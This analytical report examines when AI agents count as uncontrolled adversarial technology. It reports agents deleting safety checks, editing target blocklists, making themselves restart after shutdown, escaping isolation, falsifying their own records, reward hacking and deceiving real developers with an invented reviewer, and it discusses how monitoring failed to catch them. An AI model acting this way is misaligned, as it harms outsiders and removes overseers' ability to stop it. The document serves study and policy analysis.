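The worm's autonomy of means went further than the researchers had planned. It did several things that nobody had told it to do, all of which helped it spread. The researchers had given it a list of addresses that it must not attack, and it sometimes removed a machine from the list before targeting it. New copies also had to confirm that they were inside the test environment before they started. This check wrongly blocked copies on some machines, and several times the parent copy deleted the check and tried again. In two runs, the worm arranged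 for a copy to restart if somebody shut it down.

None of this let the worm escape the laboratory, because the main restrictions were on the computers hosting the simulation, which the worm could not reach. Guan and colleagues conclude that a restriction within an agent's reach should not count as a security boundary. The same rule is useful for defining human control, because an off switch that a machine can remove gives people control only until the machine removes it.

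Nobody chose the individual machines that the AI-driven worm attacked, just as nobody picked out the NHS for WannaCry. The author of such a worm chooses only a very broad category of target. One could still argue that the worm is simply its author's weapon, since a person gave it its purpose. An earlier section excluded the homing missile for a similar reason, but in that case an officer had chosen the ship it would hit.

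The definition also should not require autonomy of purpose. People have set the purpose in every case so far, including the Medicare break-in, so a definition with that requirement would cover almost nothing.

A machine can also end up with a purpose that no person shares without choosing that purpose itself. On the night of 2 November 1988, Morris wanted his worm to stop but had no way to command it, so it kept working toward an aim that its only author had given up.

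Whether anyone, including its author, can stop a worm after release depends mainly on how many servers or infected machines they have to reach. Controlling one server address was enough to reach PlugX, and registering one web address stopped the first version of WannaCry. The AI-driven worm had no central server to seize and no single flaw to repair, so stopping it could mean finding every copy.

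In one run, which the researchers left out of their results, they accidentally packaged the network's administrator passwords with the worm, and it spread rapidly. After 80 hours they shut down the copies by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and started a second wave of infections.

If a person has a 99 per cent chance of finding and stopping each copy of a program, the chance of stopping all 20 copies is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. With 500 copies, it is less than 1 per cent. This assumes that the copies are independent and that no command reaches them all at once.

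An author could include a shutdown command even in a worm with generated logic, but a criminal has a reason not to, because anyone who discovers the command can use it against the worm. Morris made his worm hard to kill because he worried that other programmers would kill it, and he then had trouble killing it himself.

An AI-driven worm becomes autonomous adversarial technology once neither its author nor anyone else can stop it in time. Devising its own attacks is not enough. While its author can still stop it, it is malware with unusually flexible methods. The laboratory worm never met the definition, since the researchers could presumably have switched off the computers it ran on, but Morris's much simpler worm probably met it for some hours.

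### Malicious circuits

Malware has a hardware counterpart. The NIST glossary defines "malicious logic" as hardware, firmware or software that someone intentionally puts into a system for a harmful purpose. In hardware, this means a malicious circuit, made of extra components that someone hides in a chip while designing or manufacturing it.

Suppose a saboteur at a chip maker adds a small circuit to the controller for a town's water pumps. The circuit counts the days and switches the pumps off after five years. Its encoded logic is of the simplest kind, far short of the agents that Théron and Kott describe, which can be software or hardware but must be able to decide on their own courses of action. Like the abandoned landmine, it stays ready without anyone's help, and its function is to do harm. No human controls it, because the saboteur can't reach it after the sale and the town doesn't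 know it exists.

If the circuit instead waited for a radio signal from the saboteur, a person would choose when to stop the pumps. The circuit would then be a remote-controlled weapon for as long as the saboteur kept the transmitter and intended to use it.

A malicious circuit cannot copy itself as a worm does, but the factory copies it into every chip made from the same design. It is also harder to remove, because the town can delete a malicious program or repair the flaw that let it in, but no software update can take a circuit out of a chip. If engineers discovered the circuit a month before the five years were up and a replacement controller took six weeks to arrive, they would need another way to run the pumps in the meantime.

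## How does it differ from a tool that people misuse?

Misuse usually means that a person wants to cause harm and uses the technology to do it. A burglar who forces a window with a screwdriver is misusing the screwdriver, which does nothing once he puts it down. An AI agent can keep acting after the person who started it has left, so it can end up doing things that person doesn't want.

### How risk classifications use intent

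The *International AI Safety Report* has used this test from the start. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) separates malicious use from malfunctions, which can be serious "even when users have no intention to cause harm". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) keeps that division, lists loss of control as a malfunction, and has a separate category for systemic risks, such as job losses.

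Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes malfunctions as cases where AI systems fail or "operate outside intended parameters". An agent that somebody deliberately makes unstoppable does not clearly fit this description, because it is outside anyone's control but works exactly as its maker intended.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents and sorts them by which entity caused the risk, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. It attributes 42 per cent of the risks to AI systems and 38 per cent to humans. The rest were unclear or came from the two interacting. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35 per cent. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that dividing causes between humans and AI is a simplification.

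These figures describe what people have written about, not how often harm occurs. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which applies the same scheme to reported incidents, has tagged 51 per cent of them as intentional.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify risks to whole societies by accountability. They ask whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were acting together, and whether they acted deliberately. This gives six types:

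- nobody in particular is responsible
- the effects are bigger than the creators expected
- the effects are worse than the creators expected
- the creators do not care about the harm
- criminals use the technology as a weapon
- states use it as a weapon.

The distinction between misuse and accident is hard to apply when people are indifferent to the harm. In one fictional story, a company's automated testing learns to attract users by making them create problems for each other. Employees complain, but the company is making money, so managers ignore them. Nobody there wants the harm, so it isn't misuse in the ordinary sense, but it's no longer an accident once the managers ignore the complaints.

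*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies AI systems by how they became dangerous. The cause may be a deliberate act, a mistake, the environment (such as a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory) or self-modification, and each can occur before or after deployment. Yampolskiy considers deliberate design the most dangerous cause because a malicious designer can build in all the other faults. Critch and Russell object that his scheme assumes a system's creators share one intention, which may not exist when several AI systems with different objectives are involved.

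### One hospital, five cases

Suppose an extortionist wants to disable a hospital's computer network and demand money to restore it. AI could be involved in several ways, and the hospital could also lose its network without any extortionist:

- **Advice:** He asks a chatbot how to break in and does all the work himself.
- **Step-by-step approval:** An AI agent does the work but asks for his agreement before each step.
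- **Goal only:** He tells the agent to disable the hospital's network and lets it find a way. He watches its progress and can stop it at any time.
- **Beyond recall:** He releases an agent with orders to disable hospitals across the region. It copies itself from network to network, and the copies accept no commands. One of them reaches this hospital a week later.
- **Harmless goal:** There is no extortionist. A hospital technician tells an agent to speed up the nightly backup. The agent disconnects the wards' computers to free capacity, and nobody is on duty to notice until morning.

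The table applies the four classifications to these cases. Harm at one hospital is smaller in scale than the disasters Critch and Russell have in mind, but their categories still fit.

| Case | Bengio and colleagues | Slattery and colleagues | Critch and Russell | Yampolskiy | Does a human have control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Malicious use | Human, intentional | Criminal weapon | On purpose | Yes |
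| Step-by-step approval | Malicious use | Human, intentional | Criminal weapon | On purpose | Yes |
| Goal only | Malicious use | Human or interaction, intentional | Criminal weapon | On purpose | Yes |
| Beyond recall | Malicious use, but also loss of control | Entity unclear, intentional | Criminal weapon | On purpose | No |
| Harmless goal | Malfunction | AI, intent unclear | Worse than expected | By mistake | Not until morning |

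Most of the classifications draw their main line just before the case of the harmless goal, because it is the first case without a malicious person. But humans have already lost control in the previous case, when the extortionist releases an agent that he can't recall. A definition of autonomous adversarial technology that excluded all misuse would therefore leave out that agent, even though it attacks hospitals and nobody can stop it.

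Slattery and colleagues' scheme is the hardest to apply, because it requires exactly one entity for each risk. In the beyond-recall case, a person decided to release the agent, but the agent found this hospital by itself. Intent is also unclear in the harmless-goal case. The scheme defines an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, without specifying whose goal. The agent presumably expected the wards to lose their connection, since it disconnected them, but the technician did not expect this.

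The importance of control would become clear if the hospital paid the ransom. In the goal-only case, the extortionist could call off the agent. In the beyond-recall case, the copies would carry on even if he wanted them to stop. He might well want that, since victims have little reason to pay someone who can't end the attack. If he did, nobody would want the attack any more, so by the usual test it would no longer be misuse, although it plainly was a week earlier.

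The breadth of his order matters too. If he had named this hospital and the agent had shut itself down afterwards, the case would be closer to the homing missile discussed earlier, because a person would have chosen the victim.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in the 2025 spying campaign, and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per attack. This places the campaign between cases where people approve every step and cases where they set only the goal. The attackers got into a handful of their roughly thirty targets.

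The operators entered a target, and their software then divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. The operators also told Claude it was helping with defensive security tests. According to Anthropic's full report, people approved the move from exploring a network to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to go further, and the final choice of data to take.

In one example from that report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on the review. People therefore contributed about 1 to 14 per cent of the working time at these stages.

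The share of the work is a poor measure of control, however. A judge may take five minutes to sign a search warrant that keeps police officers busy all day, but the search can't go ahead without the signature. Anthropic believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". People may have done little of the labour, but they still decided whether each attack went ahead.

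Readers have good reasons to be cautious about the account. Anthropic sees only how its own model is used, and it has a commercial interest in how capable that model appears. Its November report lists no internet addresses or malicious files that other investigators could look for, whereas its September 2026 report on misuse lists them for several cases. Anthropic also had to correct its public summary a day after publishing it, because the attack made thousands of requests in total, often several per second, and not thousands per second as first stated.

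The full report treats this speed as proof that the AI was working autonomously. But the attackers relied mostly on standard tools such as network scanners, which also send many requests a second. So speed is good evidence of automation but much weaker evidence that a model was making the decisions. Bengio and colleagues note more broadly that such reports seldom allow anyone to say confidently whether a trend in attacks is due to AI.

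Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

If these doubts are justified, people probably did more of the work than Anthropic estimates, which would make the campaign an even clearer case of misuse.

### Similar cases in 2026

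According to Anthropic, this way of working had spread by September 2026 to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. When security software detected the group's malware, the group's AI agents rewrote and retested it until it went undetected. The human operator mainly stepped in to adjust the agents' instructions.

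Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into a software company and copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 of its corporate customers. The operation took about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and concluded that the ability to orchestrate AI has replaced technical skill as what distinguishes the most dangerous attackers.

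A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates ran a search for software flaws that continued while its members were away. A criminal who sleeps while an agent attacks has no more control over it during those hours than the engineer who sleeps while the vaccines warm up. But if the agent attacks only victims he chose, he is still directing the harm, and in the morning he can stop the agent or give it new instructions.

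Attackers can also take over other people's agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) counts this as misuse, along with deploying one's own agents to do harm. Anthropic describes an attacker who planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then handed over the company's access keys. Control of the system had passed from the company to the attacker. A hijacked agent therefore does not meet the provisional definition while the hijacker is in charge.

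### Military agents beyond recall

The cases so far involve either a harmful purpose with people in control or, as in the Medicare break-in, no harmful purpose. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) examines the combination of a harmful purpose and lost control. It defines MAICAs as fully autonomous agents that plan and carry out cyber operations. When the paper was written, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed one.

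In the main example, a state instructs an autonomous agent to disrupt another country's elections. The agent identifies the electoral commission, breaks into its network and learns from internal documents that the voter rolls are printed a week before polling day. It wipes the servers and backups the day before printing. The state chose only the country and the purpose, leaving every other decision to the agent.

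Dubber and Lazar argue that AI tools could already perform almost every stage of a cyberattack nearly independently. The tools were weakest at the last stage, deciding what to do with the access they had gained. Since then, the AI-driven laboratory worm described earlier has spread for a week without human help, though spreading was its only goal.

States might build these agents for two reasons. The first is coercion, since a state can put strong pressure on another country by threatening its electricity, fuel or water. The second is deterrence. A "cyber dead hand" would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed a country's government or cut the country off from the internet, which could appeal to small states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. These reasons push states to deploy agents before testing them fully, which makes a loss of control more likely.

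Recall could fail if the software copies itself. Unlike a runaway drone, software doesn't run out of fuel or ammunition. An agent that had spread copies of itself around the world, or divided its model among many computers, could repair itself when defenders removed some parts. As with the laboratory worm, defenders would have to find every part and could never be sure they had found them all.

Dubber and Lazar argue that such an agent might not be too fragile to work without supervision, because network traffic follows published rules, which makes computer networks easier for a machine to interpret than a battlefield. The WannaCry and NotPetya worms did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 even though they did not adapt.

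Another objection is that defenders would notice a large AI model copying itself. Dubber and Lazar answer that thieves have repeatedly moved hundreds of gigabytes out of company networks without being detected in time. This is good evidence that a model could be copied unnoticed, but weaker evidence that it could keep running unnoticed, because a model split across many computers has to exchange data constantly. Dubber and Lazar accept that delays and limited bandwidth would slow such an agent and make it harder to hide, but they think a well-resourced state could solve these engineering problems within a few years.

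They also doubt that a ban would work, because cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and a state can't prove what it has without revealing the flaws its weapons exploit. They recommend preventing leaks, developing defences against such agents, and keeping manual controls and paper backups for essential services. Unlike a ban, manual controls would still help a water company after an agent had escaped.

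### Whether it remains misuse

Suppose a state builds a dead hand that attacks an enemy's power grid after 72 hours without a signal from home. As long as the government can send the signal or switch the system off, people control it. If an enemy destroys the government and the system retaliates, it does what its makers wanted, but nobody is left to stop it. If a storm cuts the country's undersea cables for four days, the system attacks a country that has done nothing. The government never wanted that attack and can't call it off.

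One view is that all of this remains misuse, or at least the use of a weapon, because people started it. *Regulating AI Agents*, for example, classifies malicious deployment as misuse even if people later lose control of the system. There are sound reasons for this view. The harm would not have happened without somebody's decision, so preventing it means influencing the people who make such decisions. An attacker also should not be able to have his crime treated as a technical failure by destroying the off switch.

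The other view is that a misused tool becomes autonomous adversarial technology once nobody can recall it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that loss of control can be intentional and could result from people's decisions to release highly agentic systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* also recognises deliberate design as a cause, but reviews evidence only on unintentional loss of control.

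The second view is right about the machine's present state, but the case can belong to both categories. A fire can be arson and also be out of control, so the police investigate who lit it while the fire brigade tries to put it out. Similarly, "misuse" describes how the harm began, and "autonomous adversarial technology" describes a machine that nobody can now direct or stop. The extortionist who releases an agent is responsible for misuse, and the agent becomes autonomous adversarial technology once nobody can stop it.

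An attacker gains nothing by destroying the off switch, because his act is still misuse even if no one can control his agent anymore. How much he owes his victims is a separate question for the courts.

The overlap makes record-keeping harder, because a database that allows only one label per case has to leave out either the attacker's intention or the loss of control. The scheme used by Slattery and colleagues already records intent separately from the entity that caused the harm, but it has no field for whether anyone could still stop the system. Adding one would let it properly record cases where an attacker deliberately releases a system that no one can then stop.

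Yampolskiy raises the related problem of how to distinguish a "malevolent AI" from a merely more effective weapon. Control provides a partial answer. An agent that wipes a voter roll on a state's orders, and that the state can call off, is a weapon, however clever it is. If the state loses contact and the agent moves on to other elections, it is no longer accurate to call it the state's weapon.

### Catastrophe without machine agency

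A machine under human control can be as dangerous as an uncontrolled one. Many accounts of AI catastrophe involve a highly capable system that makes its own plans and understands its strategic position, but people who misuse such a system can supply the planning and strategic understanding themselves.

Suppose a dictator has a system that can find weaknesses in any country's power grid but has no goals or plans of its own. He and his staff decide which countries to attack, when to strike and how to hide the preparations. Millions of people lose electricity, just as they would if the system had planned everything. This kind of misuse could also happen sooner than an autonomous attack, because a system that is good at one dangerous task may be easier to build than one that can reliably plan a long campaign alone.

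The dictator and his system together have all the agency that the usual accounts require, but whether the hostile goals are his or the system's affects what anyone can do about them. If they are his, inspectors could search the system for hostile goals and find nothing. But his staff have to send messages and spend money, which investigators can trace, and other governments can threaten him with retaliation.

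The need for human attention is becoming a weaker limit on what an operator can do. If an attack needs six human decisions, about as many as each attack in the 2025 campaign, and each decision takes ten minutes, one operator can supervise eight attacks in an eight-hour day. An operator who had to approve a hundred steps at the same pace would need more than two working days for a single attack.

Lack of human control therefore tends to make a system's damage harder to end, but not necessarily greater. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* concentrates on systems that seek power because a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. If rebels overthrow the dictator, the new government can end the attacks by ordering his staff to stop. But if his system has already copied itself beyond recall,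 the new government would have to hunt for the copies, with no more control over them than anyone else has.

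## Do the AI agent incidents of 2026 fit the definition?

In three incidents in June and July 2026, AI agents acted against outsiders although nobody had told them to. All three happened while a developer or a government institute was training or testing the agents. The same questions apply to each: who set the goal, who ordered the harmful act, what harm outsiders suffered, whether people could stop it, and how long stopping it took.

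### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In the test, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days. It set their goal and prohibited them from using any method other than the specified weakness.

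This was probably impossible for many tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent). These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones the agents later discussed with each other.

The agents got round the restrictions meant to isolate them from one another and the internet, and some falsified parts of their own records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days to investigate what the agents did next. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal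 research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags. But they believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them, and they hoped to find information about the scorer at Hugging Face. OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents could have got full marks by handing in the flags, so the attack was unnecessary even for cheating.

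Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack. The agents gave each other assignments, and one coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. METR examined 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 66 in gaining shared infrastructure or passwords more generally, and 21 in helping the other agents. An agent could have more than one of these interests.

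In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents ran their own commands on 41 worker processes that handle datasets in the company's live systems. They also obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI could have intervened earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline, fixed some weaknesses and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

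The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and was over before OpenAI noticed it. Many of the agents stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked it whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 20 July, a day after an alert on its own systems, OpenAI connected the alert to the break-in and stopped the tests.

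OpenAI describes the conduct as unintended and as "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". METR's findings on motive support this, but they also indicate that the agents had enough information to recognise the limits of their task. One agent noted in its reasoning that the user had authorised only the target server. Another continued because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. One refused to join, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it considered the plan manipulative. A scan of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

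OpenAI's training had also unintentionally encouraged this kind of behaviour. OpenAI found that a model could earn rewards in training by exploiting flaws in its environment, and that probing for such flaws became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model.

The evidence about motives is less certain than the evidence about the intrusion. The investigators relied on AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. METR warns that the agents made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and could have been deceptive without the investigators noticing.

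### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents a similar exercise, in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times, using seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July 2026, which occurred in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

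Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in their 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single agent, so they are not independent events.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, software whose code anyone can inspect and propose changes to. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent mistook two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because names and keywords happened to match. It invented a reviewer to vouch for its code and emailed the developers, pressing them to accept the code. When another user called the code malicious, the agent denied wrongdoing,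 replaced the harmful part with a new version and claimed to have corrected an accident.

AISI had set the goal, but nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused the code, though the people targeted still had to deal with the deception. AISI acknowledges that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

AISI's one-hour response did not begin until a security alert on 28 July, up to three days after the earliest unsanctioned actions. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching this kind of test as it ran.

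The difficulty of the exercise explains some of the behaviour. In a number of runs, a badly configured prompt made the exercise appear impossible to solve without exceeding the task. But AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise properly.

### Replaying the attack

The agent may simply have thought the developers were characters in the exercise, even though it noted at one point in its reasoning that GitHub, the site that hosts the project, was probably "genuinely real".

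AISI (2026) published a follow-up investigation in October. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. In some versions, they edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

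This information did not lower the attack rate. When the researchers asked directly, the model often agreed that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway in the same situation. It also gave bad reasons for believing that real targets were simulated, but never for believing that simulated targets were real. AISI calls this motivated reasoning.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) makes clear that the replay was itself a simulation, which limits what it can show. No real developer was at risk, so the model was right that its target was simulated, even if its reasons were poor. A model that suspected a replay could sensibly have ignored the edited summary, but that would not explain why the same model, when asked, answered that its attack would hurt real people. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model did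 not act on its stated judgement, but weaker evidence of what it would do to someone it had correctly identified as real.

Anthropic ran its own replay from a particular point in the original transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of these runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. Whether the attack happened therefore depended partly on the model. But Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, so the problem isn't unique to Mythos 5.

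Anthropic separately investigated incidents during its own tests and identified two recurring faults. Claude showed "biased reasoning" about whether it was on the real internet, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Neither fault implies hostility towards the people harmed.

### The Medicare portal breach

The Australian incident began with a search for information about public spending on medicines. OpenAI's experimental model got past the Medicare portal's block on 18 June 2026, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

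Nobody had asked OpenAI's models to break into Australian government websites, but the company's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that they accessed them "in ways they were not authorised to". According to the company's account, quoted in The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*, the model ran commands inside a portal, retrieved internal files, passwords and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. The agents' activity also affected websites of three other Australian agencies.

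The harm to individuals appears to have been slight. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The government still had to investigate an intrusion into its network, and Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) also notes that the agent had seen non-public files.

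OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing its models' past behaviour. OpenAI then took another 30 days to notify the agency that runs the portal. The government had not noticed the intrusion, and its investigation will examine why. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes delays in Canberra, revealed by emails and text messages, after the government learned of the breach.

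### The case against including them

One could reasonably treat these incidents as badly run tests rather than cases of adversarial, uncontrolled machines. OpenAI and AISI had switched off some of the safeguards that protect commercial products. AISI had given its agents internet access and had not specifically told them to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). People at both organizations also eventually stopped the tests.

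Experimental evidence supports the point about safeguards. OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym test with the standing instructions and software used in its coding product, Codex. In preliminary results, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside their task fell to less than one per cent of its previous level. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the attack transcripts that OpenAI checked. Ordinary customers therefore cannot be assumed to face the same risk as Hugging Face did.

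The definition applies to the system that was running, even if a safer version exists. If engineers disconnect a car's brakes for a trial and it goes through a fence, the car is out of control even though the showroom model has brakes. The missing safeguards help explain the incident and may be evidence of who was careless, but they do not mean that somebody was directing the agents.

The argument about internet access applies mainly to AISI. OpenAI had tried to keep its ExploitGym agents offline, and the block on the Medicare portal in effect denied the other agent permission to get the information. AISI did permit internet access, but obviously so that the agents could download tools. That did not give them permission to enter every system they could reach.

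The lack of explicit prohibitions is a better argument, but the evidence for it is mixed. The ExploitGym agents had a rule about which weakness to use, and many recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. On the AISI test, The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*, citing Reuters, reports OpenAI's statement that both of its agent's unsanctioned actions involved going online in ways the main prompt forbade. But AISI says it did not specifically instruct agents not to use the open internet. Both statements could be true if the prompt restricted certain kinds of access without forbidding access in general.

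The replay doesn't settle the matter because it told the model that its target was a real person but didn't order it to leave that person alone. Clear orders might well have worked, since they greatly reduced resistance in the shutdown experiments described earlier, and OpenAI's results with its Codex instructions suggest the same. This supports the view, discussed earlier, that agents do not "go rogue" but act on instructions that people failed to limit, although failing to limit instructions is different from ordering an attack.

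A more difficult objection is that the AISI agent's attack on the developers may have been an accident, because the agent may not have known that it was acting in the real world. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that the researchers did not know when the agent understood that it was. If a man shot a person he sincerely believed was a dummy, most people would call it an accident.

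The attack counts as adversarial even if the agent had mistaken the maintainer for a fictional character. On the reading adopted earlier, a machine can be adversarial without malice if harming people is a means to its goal. The agent's plan required deceiving that particular maintainer into accepting malicious code, and it wrote to him, answered objections and changed its story in response.

Ending the tests shows that people had control by then, but not that they had it earlier. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running commands on one worker to holding administrative powers across several groups of servers. OpenAI noticed eight days after the attack began. AISI's one-hour response time would have been quick enough to limit the damage only if someone at OpenAI had received an alert on 11 July.

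### What earlier experiments had established

Before these incidents, most evidence about uncontrolled AI came from experiments in artificial settings. In October 2026, Risto Uuk and colleagues published a review of its quality, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. Three of them separately rated each study on three questions and settled disagreements by majority vote:

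- Does the experiment measure the property it is supposed to measure?
- Does it cover the whole of that property?
- Would the result hold outside the laboratory?

Overall, they rate loss of control as "weakly plausible", meaning that there are signs of the problem but the studies reporting them have significant weaknesses. This is a rating of the evidence, not an estimate of probability.

| Property | Verdict on the evidence |
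|---|---|
| Agency | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (pursuing the wrong goal in new situations) | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the task as intended) | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative, because the two studies disagree |

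None of the 19 studies scored highly on whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues suspect that no study of the most dangerous properties ever could, because a responsible researcher would not release a dangerous agent among real people to see what it does. They also note that the selection of studies probably favours striking findings, since experiments in which nothing happens attract less attention.

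The review covers only models available up to mid-2025, so it does not include the agents of 2026. The incidents help address the studies' main weakness, because the agents attacked real companies and people without any researcher having planned it.

The reviewed studies had found low rates of reward hacking and had not confirmed that it would emerge under natural conditions. But at OpenAI, hundreds of agents worked for days to cheat on their tests and broke into another company in the process. It was also unclear whether models engaged in strategic deception only because artificial prompts led them to. AISI's agent kept up a false identity when a real person challenged it, without any instruction to deceive.

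The evidence on situational awareness is ambiguous. The AISI agent had enough information to conclude that GitHub was real, but it treated the people there as part of the exercise.

Some evidence counts against self-preservation as a motive. METR found that ExploitGym agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs or ruin their chances of passing, because the results would help other agents. Many of them already expected to fail, so they may have given up little by volunteering. Still, an agent whose overriding aim was to stay in operation would not behave this way.

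The incidents cannot replace controlled studies. They are weak evidence of how often agents behave this way, because companies seldom publish accounts of uneventful tests. AISI's figure of nine runs in 43 is the closest to a rate, but it comes from repeated attempts at similar exercises with the filters off.

After these incidents, the claim that agents can attack outsiders without anyone directing them no longer depends on laboratory evidence. This claim is narrower than the one Uuk and colleagues assessed, which concerns AI systems that seek power and resist correction, possibly permanently. "Weakly plausible" still seems a fair summary of their claim, because people regained control in July and all three incidents would probably count only as deviations on the severity scale described earlier.

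### Which conditions each incident meets

The table applies the four conditions of the provisional definition.

| Condition | Hugging Face | AISI test | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is an artefact | Met | Met | Met |
| It selects its activity or keeps it going | Met | Met | Met |
| The activity is against people's interests | Met, in both aim and effect | Met in aim; the worst attempts failed | Met, though the known harm was slight |
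| No human controls the activity | Met from 11 July until OpenAI noticed on 19 July | Met until the alert on 28 July, but only narrowly | Met during the break-in |

The agents chose their own methods in all three cases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also chose their own purposes to a small extent. OpenAI had given each agent a separate task, but many worked to help the group even when this did nothing for their own scores. METR reports one researcher's suggestion that training in teamwork could explain this. Helping the group was still a way of beating the test, so it was at most an unassigned secondary purpose.

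It makes sense to treat the attackers as one technology because they divided the work and shared what they found. The agent that refused to take part was as free of human direction as the others, but it is an exception because it was not working against Hugging Face.

The AISI test is the most borderline case on control. AISI stopped the agent before the malicious code did any harm, which by the earlier formula suggests that it had control over that harm. But it had time only because the maintainer had refused the code. If he had accepted it on the first day, AISI would have been too late on 28 July, when it needed an hour to stop the agent. His refusal protected his project but gave him no control over the agent, which tried again.

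No human controlled the break-in in the Medicare case. The case looked doubtful at the start of this report because OpenAI could presumably have ended the test at any time, but OpenAI did not know it had a reason to. With the monitoring it had in June, nobody there could have intervened before the agent opened the files.

On 27 June, by contrast, OpenAI's staff had noticed what the agents were doing and could have stopped the run, but judged that they did not need to. The agents were already exceeding their task, but they were under human control from the moment of the alert, and the staff used that control badly. Two weeks later, without anyone at OpenAI knowing, other agents on the same test were attacking Hugging Face.

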